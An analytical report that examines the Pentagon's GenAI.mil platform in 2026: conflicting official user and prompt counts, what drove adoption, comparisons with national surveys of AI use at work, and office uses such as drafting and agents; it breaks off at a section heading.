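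At the DefenseTalks conference on 22 September, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform. He also said, according to Harper, that about half a million of them were power users, "people that seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day". That is about 29% of the platform's users and 17% of the workforce. The remaining 1.2 million could include weekly users and people who haven't used it since the launch.

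This is a loose estimate. Mazol introduced it with "I would say" and didn't explain how many days a week someone must use AI to qualify. His description also covers how often people use the tool, not how much. Someone who asks it one short question every morning fits that description, although Harper writes that the half million use the platform "heavily".

Mazol's statement still deserves more weight than Michael's remark. Mazol was separating regular users from the total, which Michael had not tried to do. Mazol also had no obvious reason to make his own office's platform look less popular than his boss had claimed.

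The number of daily users differs somewhat from the number of power users, because power users take days off and occasional users log in on some days. If each power user logs in on four working days out of five, that gives 400,000 people on an average day. Everyone else would add nearly 60,000 if they log in once a month, or 240,000 if they log in once a week. The daily average in September would then be between 460,000 and 640,000.

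There were probably fewer in June. About 150,000 fewer people had tried the platform, and ChatGPT and Grok had not arrived.

### What the prompt count allows

In its LinkedIn post, Michael's office also gave a total of more than 57 million prompts, an average of about 44 for each of the 1.3 million users since the launch. Anyone who uses a chatbot on a given day sends it at least one prompt, so the number of users that day can't exceed the number of prompts.

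If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt every working day, they would have sent 57 million in 38 working days. GenAI.mil took at least twice as long, but exactly how long is unclear because the date of the post is uncertain. CDO Magazine's article is from 22 May, about 115 working days after the launch, excluding weekends and federal holidays. The average up to that date would be about 496,000 prompts per working day.

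The post was probably older. It reported more than 870,000 sessions with AI agents, while Claw Times, a small news site, reported over 1.1 million by 23 April. If both figures measure the same thing, the post must predate 23 April. Agent Designer became available on 10 March, and if sessions built up evenly from then, they would have passed 870,000 in mid-April. The average would then be about 655,000 prompts per working day. So the upper limit on daily users is somewhere between 500,000 and 650,000, less than half of 1.5 million.

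However, if few people used the platform over the winter and many did in May, an average since the launch would understate use at the time Michael spoke. Two other totals help to test this. Parameter and Circlo, minor news sites that probably drew on the same original report, gave 40 million prompts by 10 March. According to AFCEA's article, Hegseth reported a total of more than 77 million in June.

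| Total prompts | Assumed date of the count | Working days since launch | Average prompts per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 10 March | 62 | 645,000 |
| 57 million | 14 April | 87 | 655,000 |
| 57 million | 22 May | 115 | 496,000 |
| 77 million | 1 May | 100 | 770,000 |
| 77 million | 12 June | 129 | 597,000 |

A constant rate of 660,000 prompts per working day would fit all three totals. At that rate, the total would reach 40 million in early March, 57 million in mid-April and 77 million in late May, shortly before Hegseth quoted the last figure. If the rate was constant, the platform gained users during the spring without receiving more prompts per day, as one would expect if many newcomers tried it a few times and early users stopped using it.

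This argument is weaker if Hegseth's count of 77 million prompts was as old as the 1.3 million users he mentioned alongside it. If the count dates from 1 May, people sent 37 million prompts in the 38 working days after 10 March, or about 970,000 a day. That would be a real increase, but still over half a million a day fewer than if 1.5 million people each sent one prompt daily.

None of these totals covers the last days before Michael's remark on 12 June, so a sudden jump is possible. But use would have had to rise by at least half within about six weeks, or to more than double if the steady rate is right. It would then have had to fall to roughly Mazol's half million by September, just after two popular new products arrived. No official has described such a rise or fall.

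The way the department counts prompts could also change the ceiling on human users. If the 57 million leaves out requests that people typed to agents, the true total is higher, but even at ten requests per session, 870,000 sessions would add only 8.7 million, or 15%. If the total includes steps that agents carried out automatically, the ceiling is lower. Counting only working days already raises the ceiling in the department's favour, because the total includes prompts from troops and civilians who work at weekends.

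The realistic number of daily users is also far below that ceiling, since people who use a chatbot usually send it more than one prompt. If each person sends three prompts a day, 660,000 prompts come from 220,000 people, and if each sends five, they come from about 130,000. The Army's CamoGPT's usage suggests an even lower number. Its daily users were about 5% of everyone who had tried it, and 5% of 1.3 million is 65,000 people. Each would have needed to send about ten prompts a day, which is plausible for someone redrafting a memo.

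This makes Mazol's half million look high too. If 400,000 power users had been active on an average day in the spring, they would have averaged fewer than two prompts each, even if nobody else had used the platform. Either regular use grew a great deal between the spring and September, or Mazol used a loose definition of "power user". Some growth is plausible because ChatGPT was added three weeks before he spoke, but the department has not published a prompt total for September that would show it.

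### Two million users in one week

Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham's (2026) article *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* attributed that figure to "the Pentagon's top AI officer". The description fits Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, who also spoke at DefenseTalks on 22 September.

Taken literally, Graham's figure of 2 million weekly users and Mazol's total of 1.7 million cannot both be right. Everyone who uses GenAI.mil in a given week also counts toward the total number of people who have ever used it, so the total cannot be smaller than the weekly figure.

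Mazol's number may have been out of date. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stanley had already given a figure of 1.7 million in early July, and Fortune (2026) repeated it on 1 September when it reported the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok. The total had been growing by about 150,000 a month in the spring. It is unlikely to have stopped growing for the eleven weeks after Stanley gave his figure, particularly since the two new products were on the site for the last three. At the spring rate, it would have reached about 2.1 million by the time Mazol spoke.

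That removes the contradiction in the totals but creates another problem. It would mean that 2 million of the roughly 2.1 million people who had ever used GenAI.mil, nearly all of them, used it in the same week. That would be rare for any service, and strange for one on which fewer than a third of users are regulars.

Three other explanations are each more likely than 2 million different people using the platform that week. The figure could be a count of visits or logins, which would easily reach 2 million if half a million power users each visited four times. It could also be the sum of the users of the platform's now three separate products, which would count twice anyone who tried both ChatGPT and Gemini. Or the official may have meant that the running total of users passed 2 million that week.

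Even if the figure is right as reported, it doesn't confirm Michael's claim of daily use. It would describe weekly use in September, with three companies' models available. Two million people could use AI weekly, with only half a million of them using it nearly every day.

### The measures that would settle it

The question could be answered with the average number of different people who sent GenAI.mil at least one prompt on each working day in June 2026. The department should be able to produce this figure, since staff log in with their common access cards. The same average for September would show whether ChatGPT and Grok brought people back or mostly attracted first-time visitors.

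The department would also need to publish its counting rules. The most important are how many days of use a month make someone a power user and whether a person who uses two of the three products is counted once or twice. The rules should also cover policy searches in GAMECHANGER, which was due to move onto GenAI.mil on 26 June. If looking up a regulation there makes someone an AI user, the total could rise without any increase in chatbot use.

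About 500,000 people tried the platform in its first week, according to Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public sector business, as quoted by Nextgov. The share of December's users who were still active in June would be the best indication of how much of the 1.5 million was curiosity, and a better measure of the platform's usefulness than any running total. Monthly prompt totals would be nearly as useful, and less open to argument about who counts as a user.

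## When did the growth happen, and what drove it?

GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users by 2 February 2026, less than eight weeks after it opened. That is 73% of the 1.5 million Michael reported in June. The total rose much more slowly afterwards, so most of the growth came from causes already present in December and January. The most likely are the launch campaign, which included an on-screen invitation and an emailed instruction from Hegseth, and the closure of NIPRGPT three weeks later.

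### The counts in order

Officials worded their counts differently, but nearly all the counts appear to be lifetime totals. An unnamed Pentagon official counted "unique users" in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, and Jacob Glassman counted "discrete users" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* uses the phrase "have used the platform". Two of the summer figures come from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

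| Date | Count and wording | Who gave it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | About 500,000 in the first week | Karen Dahut of Google | Nextgov |
| 2 February 2026 | "1.1 million unique users" | Unnamed Pentagon official | DefenseScoop |
| 9 February | More than "one million unique users" | Department release | Department of War |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million "discrete users" | Jacob Glassman | DefenseScoop |
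| 23 April | More than 1.3 million "actively" using it | Gavin Kliger | Nextgov |
| 1 May | Over 1.3 million who "have used the platform" | Department release | War Department |
| 19 May | 1.4 million who "have used our GenAI tools" | Emil Michael | Senate transcript |
| 20 May | About 1.5 million AI users | Emil Michael | War Department news story |
| Reported 22 May, probably older | 1.3 million users | LinkedIn post by Michael's office | CDO Magazine |
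| 12 June | 1.5 million "using AI every day" | Emil Michael | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million who "have used" it | CDAO release | CDAO |
| 30 June | Almost 1.7 million users | Cameron Stanley | Kelley |
| 31 August | 1.7 million users | The department | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 22 September | 1.7 million who "have used GenAI.mil" | James Mazol | Harper |
| Reported 24 September | More than 2 million in one week | "Top AI officer" | Graham |

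The table omits two larger figures from the winter because they count people who had access to GenAI.mil rather than people who used it. On 12 January, Gizmodo reported, Hegseth thanked Google for getting Gemini "to about 3 million users". OpenAI made the same mistake on 9 February, when it described GenAI.mil as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". In a release that day, the department reported just over a million users.

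GenAI.mil gained about 500,000 users in its first week and another 600,000 over the next seven weeks, or roughly 600,000 a month across the whole period. From then until 23 April, it gained only about 75,000 a month, going by Kliger's figure. The pace then doubled to about 150,000 a month until late June. Officials round their numbers, which could explain part of the spring recovery but not the drop after February, which is far too large.

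Some slowdown was inevitable, because the keenest people log in first and leave fewer to recruit. But on 2 February nearly two million of the department's 3 million people had still not tried the platform. The monthly gain in users fell by almost nine-tenths, while the number of people left to recruit had fallen by little more than a third. This suggests that the launch had a strong one-time effect and that people who ignored it were hard to persuade later.

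Officials gave the total as 1.7 million users three times in twelve weeks during the summer. They were probably repeating an old number, so growth may not have stopped. The total could not have fallen, because the department counts everyone who has logged in at least once.

People who leave the department probably also stay in the total unless someone removes them, and recruits and new contractors keep adding to it. The total can therefore rise even if the share of current staff who have tried the platform stays the same. Mazol's "1.7 million of our 3 million" may include people who no longer work there.

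### The launch campaign

On 9 December workers saw a pop-up with a GenAI.mil logo, the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) describes posters on the Pentagon's walls with Hegseth's likeness and nearly the same slogan. Hegseth then emailed all staff.

Complying was also easy, because staff could reach the site from their usual computers with the card they already carried. By contrast, the Army had asked units to pay for tokens on its Workspace after the first month. The department also reported in February that GenAI.mil had been up 100% of the time since launch.

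The main evidence that the campaign worked is that 500,000 people logged in during the first week. At that point, NIPRGPT was still running, neither the AI strategy nor the services' orders existed, and few people could have finished any training. An invitation from the top of the department is the simplest explanation for the surge, though the number of logins is little evidence of how many people found the tool useful.

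Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing DefenseScoop's December reporting, writes that some service members and workers did not know about the platform at launch and that the pop-up made others suspicious. It is unclear whether a better-prepared launch would have brought in even more people in the first days.

### The closure of NIPRGPT

The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026. After GenAI.mil opened, the Air Force brought the date forward to 31 December 2025 and told users to move their work to the new platform or another approved system, DefenseScoop reported. That gave them about three weeks. The Air Force provided no export tool, and files did not transfer automatically. In its memo to staff, it admitted that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need".

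NIPRGPT's closure can explain a large part of GenAI.mil's early growth, but not all of it. Anyone who relied on NIPRGPT had a practical reason to try GenAI.mil during the weeks when its user count was rising fastest. The older tool had more than 700,000 lifetime users, but many of them had probably stopped using it long before it closed and had nothing to move. Even if 700,000 had all switched by 2 February, another 400,000 of GenAI.mil's users must have come from elsewhere.

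Those who did switch raised GenAI.mil's user count but not the number of people in the department who used AI. The department repeated this on a smaller scale in June, when it closed the separate GAMECHANGER application and moved its search of more than 50,000 policy documents to GenAI.mil. The user count went from over 1.6 million on 23 June to almost 1.7 million a week later. But officials rounded these figures, and the actual rise could have been, for example, from 1.67 million to 1.69 million, so the effect of the move may have been tiny.

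### The AI strategy and the services' orders

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth sent to senior leaders and commanders on 9 January. The department called for an "AI-first" force and named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", most of them for combat and intelligence. The sixth, GenAI.mil, is meant to give all 3 million staff access to leading AI models "at all classification levels".

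The strategy puts pressure on leaders rather than ordering individuals to log in. Hegseth directed the department to treat "adoption rates as decisive variables" and required monthly progress reports on each project to the deputy secretary and to Michael. He also told the CDAO to devise measures of how much people used AI systems and how the systems affected missions. Future funding was to depend mainly on those measures.

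This gave anyone running an AI project a good reason to increase the number of users and publicise it. Unusually, Michael's office had built GenAI.mil and also received the reports on its progress. The strategy required evidence of impact as well as use, but every figure in the table above measures use. A programme manager can raise a user count by getting people to log in once, which is much easier than showing that their work has improved.

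The military services formally adopted the platform over the following weeks. In January, the Marine Corps named it the preferred platform in a service-wide message. Late that month, the Army, Air Force and Space Force announced on social media that they were turning to it too. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote that his two services were "phasing out legacy AI systems", Perez reported. The Navy went furthest, with a spokesperson telling DefenseScoop on 2 February that GenAI.mil was "the mandated platform" for everyone in the Navy department who uses such tools.

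The Army kept some of its older AI tools running. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, did not adopt GenAI.mil and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton. Coast Guard members could reportedly still open GenAI.mil on their work devices, so a few of its users may not be among the Pentagon's 3 million people.

These orders came too late to explain most of the first 1.1 million users. If they had brought in many new people, the count should have risen quickly in February and March, but that was part of its slowest period. The orders may have done more to keep people on the platform, since a sailor or airman who wanted a chatbot at work now had fewer alternatives. A lifetime total can't show that effect, because it stays the same whether or not existing users return.

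### Home use, training and new features

Michael attributed the growth to people already using chatbots at home. "So we just put it in front of them," he said at Hudson. Half a million people tried the platform in a week with little or no instruction, which fits his explanation, but curiosity about a pop-up or obedience to Hegseth's email would have had the same effect. Michael cited no survey of what staff used at home.

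The arrival of ChatGPT on 31 August offered a rough but inconclusive test of his explanation. The department promoted it as a "familiar commercial experience", and it was probably the chatbot most staff knew best. If familiarity attracted people, many who had ignored Gemini should have logged in that September. Mazol's unchanged figure of 1.7 million suggests that they didn't, but the report of 2 million users in one week suggests that they did.

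Training was probably a minor cause of the growth. The department offered free courses from the first day, and Michael said that by 12 June 50,000 people had signed up and there was a waiting list. That is about 3% of 1.5 million users. Others may have watched online lessons without signing up, but most people evidently started without a course. The waiting list suggests instead that people who had heard of the platform wanted to get more out of it.

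New AI models can't have contributed much to the 1.5 million users. Breaking Defense wrote that the platform had added Grok three days before Christmas, but that report was probably premature, like the other early reports of Grok's arrival.

Agent Designer arrived in time to contribute to the growth, but it probably gave existing users more to do rather than attracting many new ones. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, announced it on 10 March, and by 23 April users had built about 100,000 agents. Even if a different person had built each one, that would be only about 8% of the platform's users, and the user count was rising slowly in those weeks. The tool may have contributed more from late April, after the CDAO had begun releasing ready-made agents.

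The CDAO also set up a task force to speed up adoption. By July it was already streamlining work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). This kind of help could persuade people who weren't persuaded by a poster, but it reaches one unit at a time.

Workload is a more plausible reason for the faster growth in spring. In April Glassman said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through the Deferred Resignation Program, which paid federal employees who agreed to leave for several months. He added that the war with Iran was affecting most of the department almost every day. Fewer people had more to do, and many of them had a free drafting tool on their computers. But Glassman gave no figures linking staff losses to use of the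 platform, and the resignations had begun well before the spring.

### Chosen or required use?

Hegseth wrote in his email, "I expect every member of the department to log in". In a military organisation, many people would take that as an order. DefenseScoop's February article reflects the ambiguity, calling the instruction a "department-wide mandate" in its text but saying in a photo caption that employees are "highly encouraged" to use the tool.

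If it was an order, nobody enforced it across the department. Six months later, about half of the 3 million people it covered had not logged in. The parts of the email that the department published mention no penalty, and the January strategy sets none for individual staff.

The Navy calls GenAI.mil the "mandated" platform, which most naturally means that sailors who use generative AI should use it there. The wording doesn't clearly require every sailor to use AI.

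Much of the pressure seems to have come from managers and workloads rather than formal orders. Glassman said of the workforce, "We're encouraging them to use it, they're pressurized to use it," and told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. He told a short-staffed team to use the platform for its report to Congress, and the team had little choice because he was not willing to tell Congress there would be no report.

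Repeated use is better evidence than a first login that people chose to use the tool. An email sent nine months earlier is unlikely to explain Mazol's half a million near-daily users, but some of them may keep returning because their office has lost staff or their supervisor expects it.

Comparing the services would help separate the two. Soldiers still had some of the Army's older AI tools, while the Navy had made GenAI.mil its mandated platform. If similar shares of soldiers and sailors in similar office jobs used GenAI.mil regularly, the Navy's order probably made little difference. The department would need to publish figures by service and type of job to allow this comparison, because all the counts in the table are for the department as a whole.

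## Is just under half the workforce a high or a low share?

Just under half the workforce is a high share for a tool that had been open for six months, if anyone who has logged in once counts as a user. Regular use looks ordinary, since by September 2026 about one in six people in the department used generative AI nearly every day, close to the share of American employees who report using AI daily at work. Press reports put the share of users at 43% or 50% because they divide the same 1.5 million users by different workforce totals. Official personnel figures point to about 46%.

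### Who makes up the workforce

The Department of War's *Defense Manpower Profile Report* (2026) estimates the number of troops and civilian employees for fiscal year 2026. It leaves out contractors, who may also use GenAI.mil. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives a partial 2024 figure for contractors in full-time equivalents (hours of work converted into full-time jobs).

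| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Active-duty troops | 1,302,800 |
| National Guard | 431,300 |
| Reserve | 334,400 |
| Civilian employees | 802,996 |
| Troops and civilians together | 2,871,496 |
| Service contractors, full-time equivalents | about 400,620 |
| Everyone above | about 3.27 million |

Michael's 1.5 million users are 46% of that last total, and the share is the same with more recent counts. USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?* (2026) puts the number of troops at about 2.12 million in March 2026. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Civilian Workforce* (2026) that civilian numbers fell by about 78,000 during 2025, to 714,780, after the department froze hiring and paid people to resign. With those figures, the workforce is about 3.24 million.

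Michael didn't break down either of his totals, but both are defensible as round numbers. Troops and civilians alone come to nearly 3 million. But at the launch, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out GenAI platform to all personnel, using Google’s Gemini* described the 3 million as including contractors. That would leave room for only about 130,000 of them, a third of the official contractor count.

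A total workforce of 3.5 million would require about 630,000 contractors. That is possible because the official contractor figure covers only purchases above $3 million in four categories of services, and two part-time contractors can count as one full-time equivalent. But many people on defense contracts work at their own companies and may have no access to the department's network. Including them in the workforce lowers the share of users for reasons unrelated to how attractive the platform is.

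### Who could have logged in

The best denominator would be the number of people who have a common access card and can use the unclassified network, but the department has not published that number for GenAI.mil. The closest figure is an older estimate, reported by AFCEA, from Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, then head of the Defense Information Systems Agency, who said the department's networks had 3 million users. If that is still about right, 50% is a better estimate of the share than 43%. However, the 3 million may be a round figure for the whole workforce rather than a count of accounts.

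Having an account doesn't guarantee easy access. The Guard and Reserve make up 27% of the troops and civilians in the table, and most of their members serve part-time. When the Army restricted how soldiers could reach their email in 2024, one active-duty soldier complained that the time allowed for registration was too short for part-time soldiers who didn't live near a base with access to the unclassified network (Breaking Defense, 2024). GenAI.mil requires the same network. A reservist who spends one weekend a month with the unit may have more urgent work than trying a chatbot.

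For years some soldiers had no standard email account either. When the Army moved to its current email and office software, it transferred 895,000 accounts and planned an alternative for another 250,000 people, or about one in five, according to the U.S. Army's *Cohesive teams drive NETCOM’s continuous improvement, Army 365 migration*. The U.S. Army's *NETCOM continues modernization efforts* (2023) lists new soldiers, cadets, reservists and Guard members among those without department email. The Army gave many of them Google accounts, then closed those in February 2025 and told users to move to the standard system. By the time GenAI.mil opened, the lack of an account was probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of a computer.

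Without the part-time troops of the Guard and Reserve, the workforce in the table falls to about 2.5 million. Even if all 1.5 million users came from that group, 40% of it, or about a million people, would never have logged in. The real number of full-time staff who hadn't tried the platform must be higher, because some of the users were reservists.

Many of those people may have little use for a chatbot at work. About 148,000 active-duty troops are trainees or students, including recruits in basic training. Some students, such as officers writing essays at a staff college, would have a clear use for GenAI.mil. The civilians include nurses, mechanics and more than 10,000 employees of the agency that runs the military's grocery stores. The manpower report sorts people by service, rank and status, not by whether they work at a desk, so it can't show what share of the department's office workers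 use the platform.

### Compared with other workers

Surveys of individual workers offer the closest comparison, because they also count people. The polling company Gallup regularly asks a random sample of US employees how often they use AI at work. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) gives the results for April to June, when Michael spoke, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives those for August. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* gives combined results for federal and state workers in late 2025.

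| Group | Any use | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employees, April to June 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| US employees, August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |
| Public-sector employees, late 2025 | 43% | 21% | Not given |
| The department, June 2026 | 43% to 50% | Unknown | Unknown |
| The department, September 2026 | 49% to 57% | Unknown | 14% to 17%, "pretty much every day" |

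The ranges for the department depend on whether its workforce is counted as 3.5 million or 3 million. Its September figures, 1.7 million users and roughly half a million power users, come from James Mazol.

On these numbers, the department looks like an average American employer. The balance between regular and occasional users is similar too. Daily users are about 30% of the people in Gallup's August survey who use AI at work, and Mazol's power users are 29% of those who have tried GenAI.mil. Daily use in the department is well below Gallup's figures of 44% for technology companies and 29% for finance. It is within or near the range of 8% to 17% for the seven industries that use AI least, which is unsurprising because the workforce includes infantry and aircraft mechanics as well as analysts.

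Gallup's figures and the department's differ in ways that partly offset each other. Gallup counts people who say they use AI at least a few times a year, while the department counts anyone who has logged in once, an easier standard to meet. But Gallup's respondents can include any AI tool they use for work, even a chatbot on their own phone. A soldier who uses only the Army's CamoGPT would count in Gallup's survey but not in GenAI.mil's total.

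The comparison for June would be much less favorable to GenAI.mil if the platform's prompt totals are a good guide to its use. If each user sent three to five prompts a day, only 4% to 7% of 3 million people used it on a typical working day in the spring. Nationally, 15% of employees said they used AI every day.

Makridis's figures also offer a comparison for the department's starting point. Late in 2025, 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work at least occasionally, up from 28% in spring 2024. Michael's 80,000 users would have been about 2% of the department in the same period. A gap that wide is hard to explain by unclear rules alone. NIPRGPT's 700,000 lifetime users were about 23% of 3 million people, which is still low but much more believable.

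### Why Fortune's business figures don't fit

Rogelberg, writing in Fortune, compared the Pentagon's 43% with a Census Bureau survey in which 19.5% of companies were using AI in May 2026. The figure was 36.1% among establishments with more than 250 employees, and companies expected overall use to reach 22.7% within six months. Rogelberg used these numbers to argue that slow adoption was a wider problem. The Census figures are shares of firms, while the Pentagon's is a share of people, so the comparison doesn't support that argument. Nor does it show that the Pentagon was more than twice as advanced as American business.

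The Census Bureau asks each business whether any part of it has used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so one employee using it is enough for a yes. If the Pentagon were a company in the survey, it would have counted as an adopter when NIPRGPT opened in 2024, and adding another million users would not have changed its answer.

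Suppose an insurance company has 910 employees, 300 of whom use AI, and nine cafés have ten employees each, none of whom use it. Only 10% of these firms use AI, but of the 1,000 workers, 91% work for a firm that uses it and 30% use it themselves.

Real figures show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in a Census survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the share to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The 32% is a share of people whose employer uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. In a different survey that asked individuals in November 2025, about 41% said they used generative AI for work, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Some of them probably used it at firms that would have reported not using AI.

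Fortune also overstated small changes. Rogelberg wrote that adoption "actually ticked down" to 19.5%, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate hovered between 17% and 20% from December to May and grew over the period. Comparisons with earlier years also need care because the Census Bureau's question now covers more kinds of work. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI used in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

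The article's other business source, a Goldman Sachs AI adoption tracker dated March 2026, adds little independent evidence. Rogelberg cites it as finding that 80% of companies were not adopting AI, which implies that about 20% were, close to the Census survey's 19.5%. He attributes the May figure to the Census Bureau, and a March tracker could not have contained it. Fortune introduces these figures as being about "the public sector", although they are for companies.

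### Compared with other federal agencies

For government, Rogelberg turned to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which relies largely on agencies' inventories of their AI uses. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than the year before, and five large agencies accounted for over half of them.

These inventories count uses of AI, not users, so a chatbot open to a whole department and a program for three fraud investigators can each be one entry. Large agencies reported 211 uses on average and small ones five, but large agencies also have more kinds of work. An agency could have a long list and few employees who use AI, or a short list and many, so the study can't show whether half is a high share for a federal department.

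The Brookings research is more useful on what slows agencies down. Brookings interviewed current and former government technologists, and several who had successfully expanded pilot projects stressed the importance of a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment. Nearly 60% of the reported uses with a known status were still in pilots or earlier stages. GenAI.mil avoided much of that delay because the defense secretary publicly backed it and the department opened it to everyone at once.

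### Fast, or incomplete?

GenAI.mil's growth looks fast compared with the usual pace of public-sector AI adoption. It reached roughly half the department in six months, although former NIPRGPT users gave it a head start. Public-sector AI use rose by 15 percentage points in the 18 months to late 2025. New office software can also fail in the military even when it is free to the user. Fewer than 16% of the intended military users took up the Army's Google accounts, according to the U.S. Army's *Army to sunset Army Google Workspace accounts*, and the Army gave low demand as its reason for ending the trial.

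The case for calling adoption incomplete starts from the department's own description of the rollout. In his launch email, quoted in eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*, Hegseth said the tool was "available on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors". If that was true, lack of access can't explain why half of them never opened it. If many people could not in practice reach the site, the department overstated what it had achieved in December.

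A tougher comparison supports this second reading. In public-sector organisations that had already adopted AI, Makridis found that 78% of employees used it at least occasionally where managers gave little support, and 88% where they gave a lot. The department had also adopted AI, and its top leader was urging everyone to use it, yet it reached only about half its workforce. Those organisations probably have more office workers, and employees who never use AI may not know that their employer has adopted it. Both would push the percentages up, but a gap of around 30 points is too large to dismiss.

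The gap was larger for frequent use. In the same organisations, 65% of employees with supportive managers used AI at least several times a week, compared with 37% of those without. People who chose to use AI may also have had managers who liked it, so the difference doesn't prove that support caused the use. But it fits Makridis's point that many people with access to AI ignore it because they don't see how it applies to their work. A supply sergeant can learn that the tool exists from a poster of Hegseth, but the sergeant's supervisor is better placed to show which of the week's forms it could help with.

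## What do people use it for, and does it save time?

People use GenAI.mil mostly for office work, such as drafting evaluations, memos and job descriptions and summarising long documents. It probably saves many of them some time on first drafts, but officials have supported this with anecdotes and round numbers rather than measurements. Michael's claim that AI can cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five was an illustration, and he cited no study for it.

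### Drafting, summarising and searching

A little over a week after the launch, staff told reporters they had used the platform for awards packages, emails, memorandums, performance reviews and orders, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures, a unit's written instructions for routine tasks. He drafted an outline, told the model what to include and got back points he had not considered. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans said the drafts were fine but lacked military terminology and contained some generic filler.

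Some personnel were already using public chatbots for these tasks. GenAI.mil may have saved them little extra time, but it gave them an approved place to work with controlled unclassified information.

Google's *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) lists similar uses: first drafts of white papers and acquisition documents, summaries of data-heavy files, and briefing materials for leaders. Michael's simplest example at Hudson was a job description. The public evidence on contracting is thinner. DefenseScoop illustrated its report on Michael's remarks with a photograph of Staff Sgt. Shavon Scott, a contracting officer at Fort Hood, Texas. The caption credits generative AI with streamlining contract support but doesn't explain which steps it speeds up.

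Personnel evaluations are a tempting use because they are frequent, formulaic and tedious. An article in Small Wars Journal describes military leaders using chatbots for evaluations, awards and counseling statements (written records of a leader's talks with a subordinate). It argues that the models are excellent at proofreading and tidying administrative prose but cannot replace leadership. That seems right. A chatbot can safely shorten what a sergeant wrote about a soldier, but it did not watch the soldier work, so any judgment it adds is a guess that could affect a promotion.

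People use GAMECHANGER to find rules in defense policy rather than to write. The tool moved to GenAI.mil on 26 June as a test version, with the full version due later in the summer. The CDAO wrote that GAMECHANGER often cut research "from months down to hours". Even if that is accurate, it describes the tool before the move, so the time saved can't be attributed to GenAI.mil.

### Agents, and how many are in use

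A sergeant who regularly writes after-action reports, which set out the lessons of an exercise or operation, could use Agent Designer to build an agent that drafts them. The sergeant describes the job in ordinary English, answers the tool's questions and uploads the unit's template. After that, the sergeant can paste notes into the agent and get a draft in the right format.

An unnamed official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) that after-action reports and staff estimates (assessments of what an operation would require) were among the most popular uses for agents. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* also mentions tools that help financial managers analyse data and agents that turn images into memos. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that some ready-made agents were also available from the start.

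Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tested the tool that spring for DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. He built an agent that wrote a news brief every morning on personnel recovery, the military's work of rescuing missing or captured people. The agent could write the brief but not email it, even to Schaeffer. It could use public sources and uploaded files but not his email or his organisation's shared folders. The department had announced that users could share agents with their teams "for immediate deployment", but Schaeffer had to add colleagues one at a time and could not send them a link. An agent like this saves its owner some writing, but people still have to do much of the collecting and distributing by hand.

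By mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool's release, users had built 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense. Glassman told a conference on 23 April that reaching that number had taken two weeks, but he was probably counting from when the CDAO began releasing its own agents. In June the CDAO wrote that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents. That is consistent with the April count, because at about 20,000 new agents a week, the total would have passed 300,000 by late June. Press reports that still gave "more than 100,000" in June were probably repeating the April figure.

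Officials have not said how many of these agents people use. The best clue is the number of sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. In mid-April there were about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent. Breaking Defense notes that a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions a week. If 50 agents had 2,000 sessions each, 80,000 sessions would remain for the other 103,000 or so agents, and at least 22,000 of them would have gone unused that week.

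At 180,000 sessions a week, at most 15% of the platform's users could have been using agents in a given week, even if every session belonged to a different person. Glassman put the number of users at more than 1.2 million that month. Agent use may also have fallen after the initial rush, since 1.1 million sessions in under five weeks averages more than 220,000 a week, well above the 180,000 that the official gave as the current average.

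An idle agent isn't necessarily a failure, because someone may have built it for a single task or an annual report. But the number of agents built is a poor measure of time saved. At the DefenseTalks conference in September, Cameron Stanley said the department was looking at changing how it fits agents into its work, Harper reported. Stanley was also worried about computing capacity and wanted models no larger than their tasks required. An agent that thousands of people run every week uses far more capacity than thousands of unused agents.

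### From 200 hours to five

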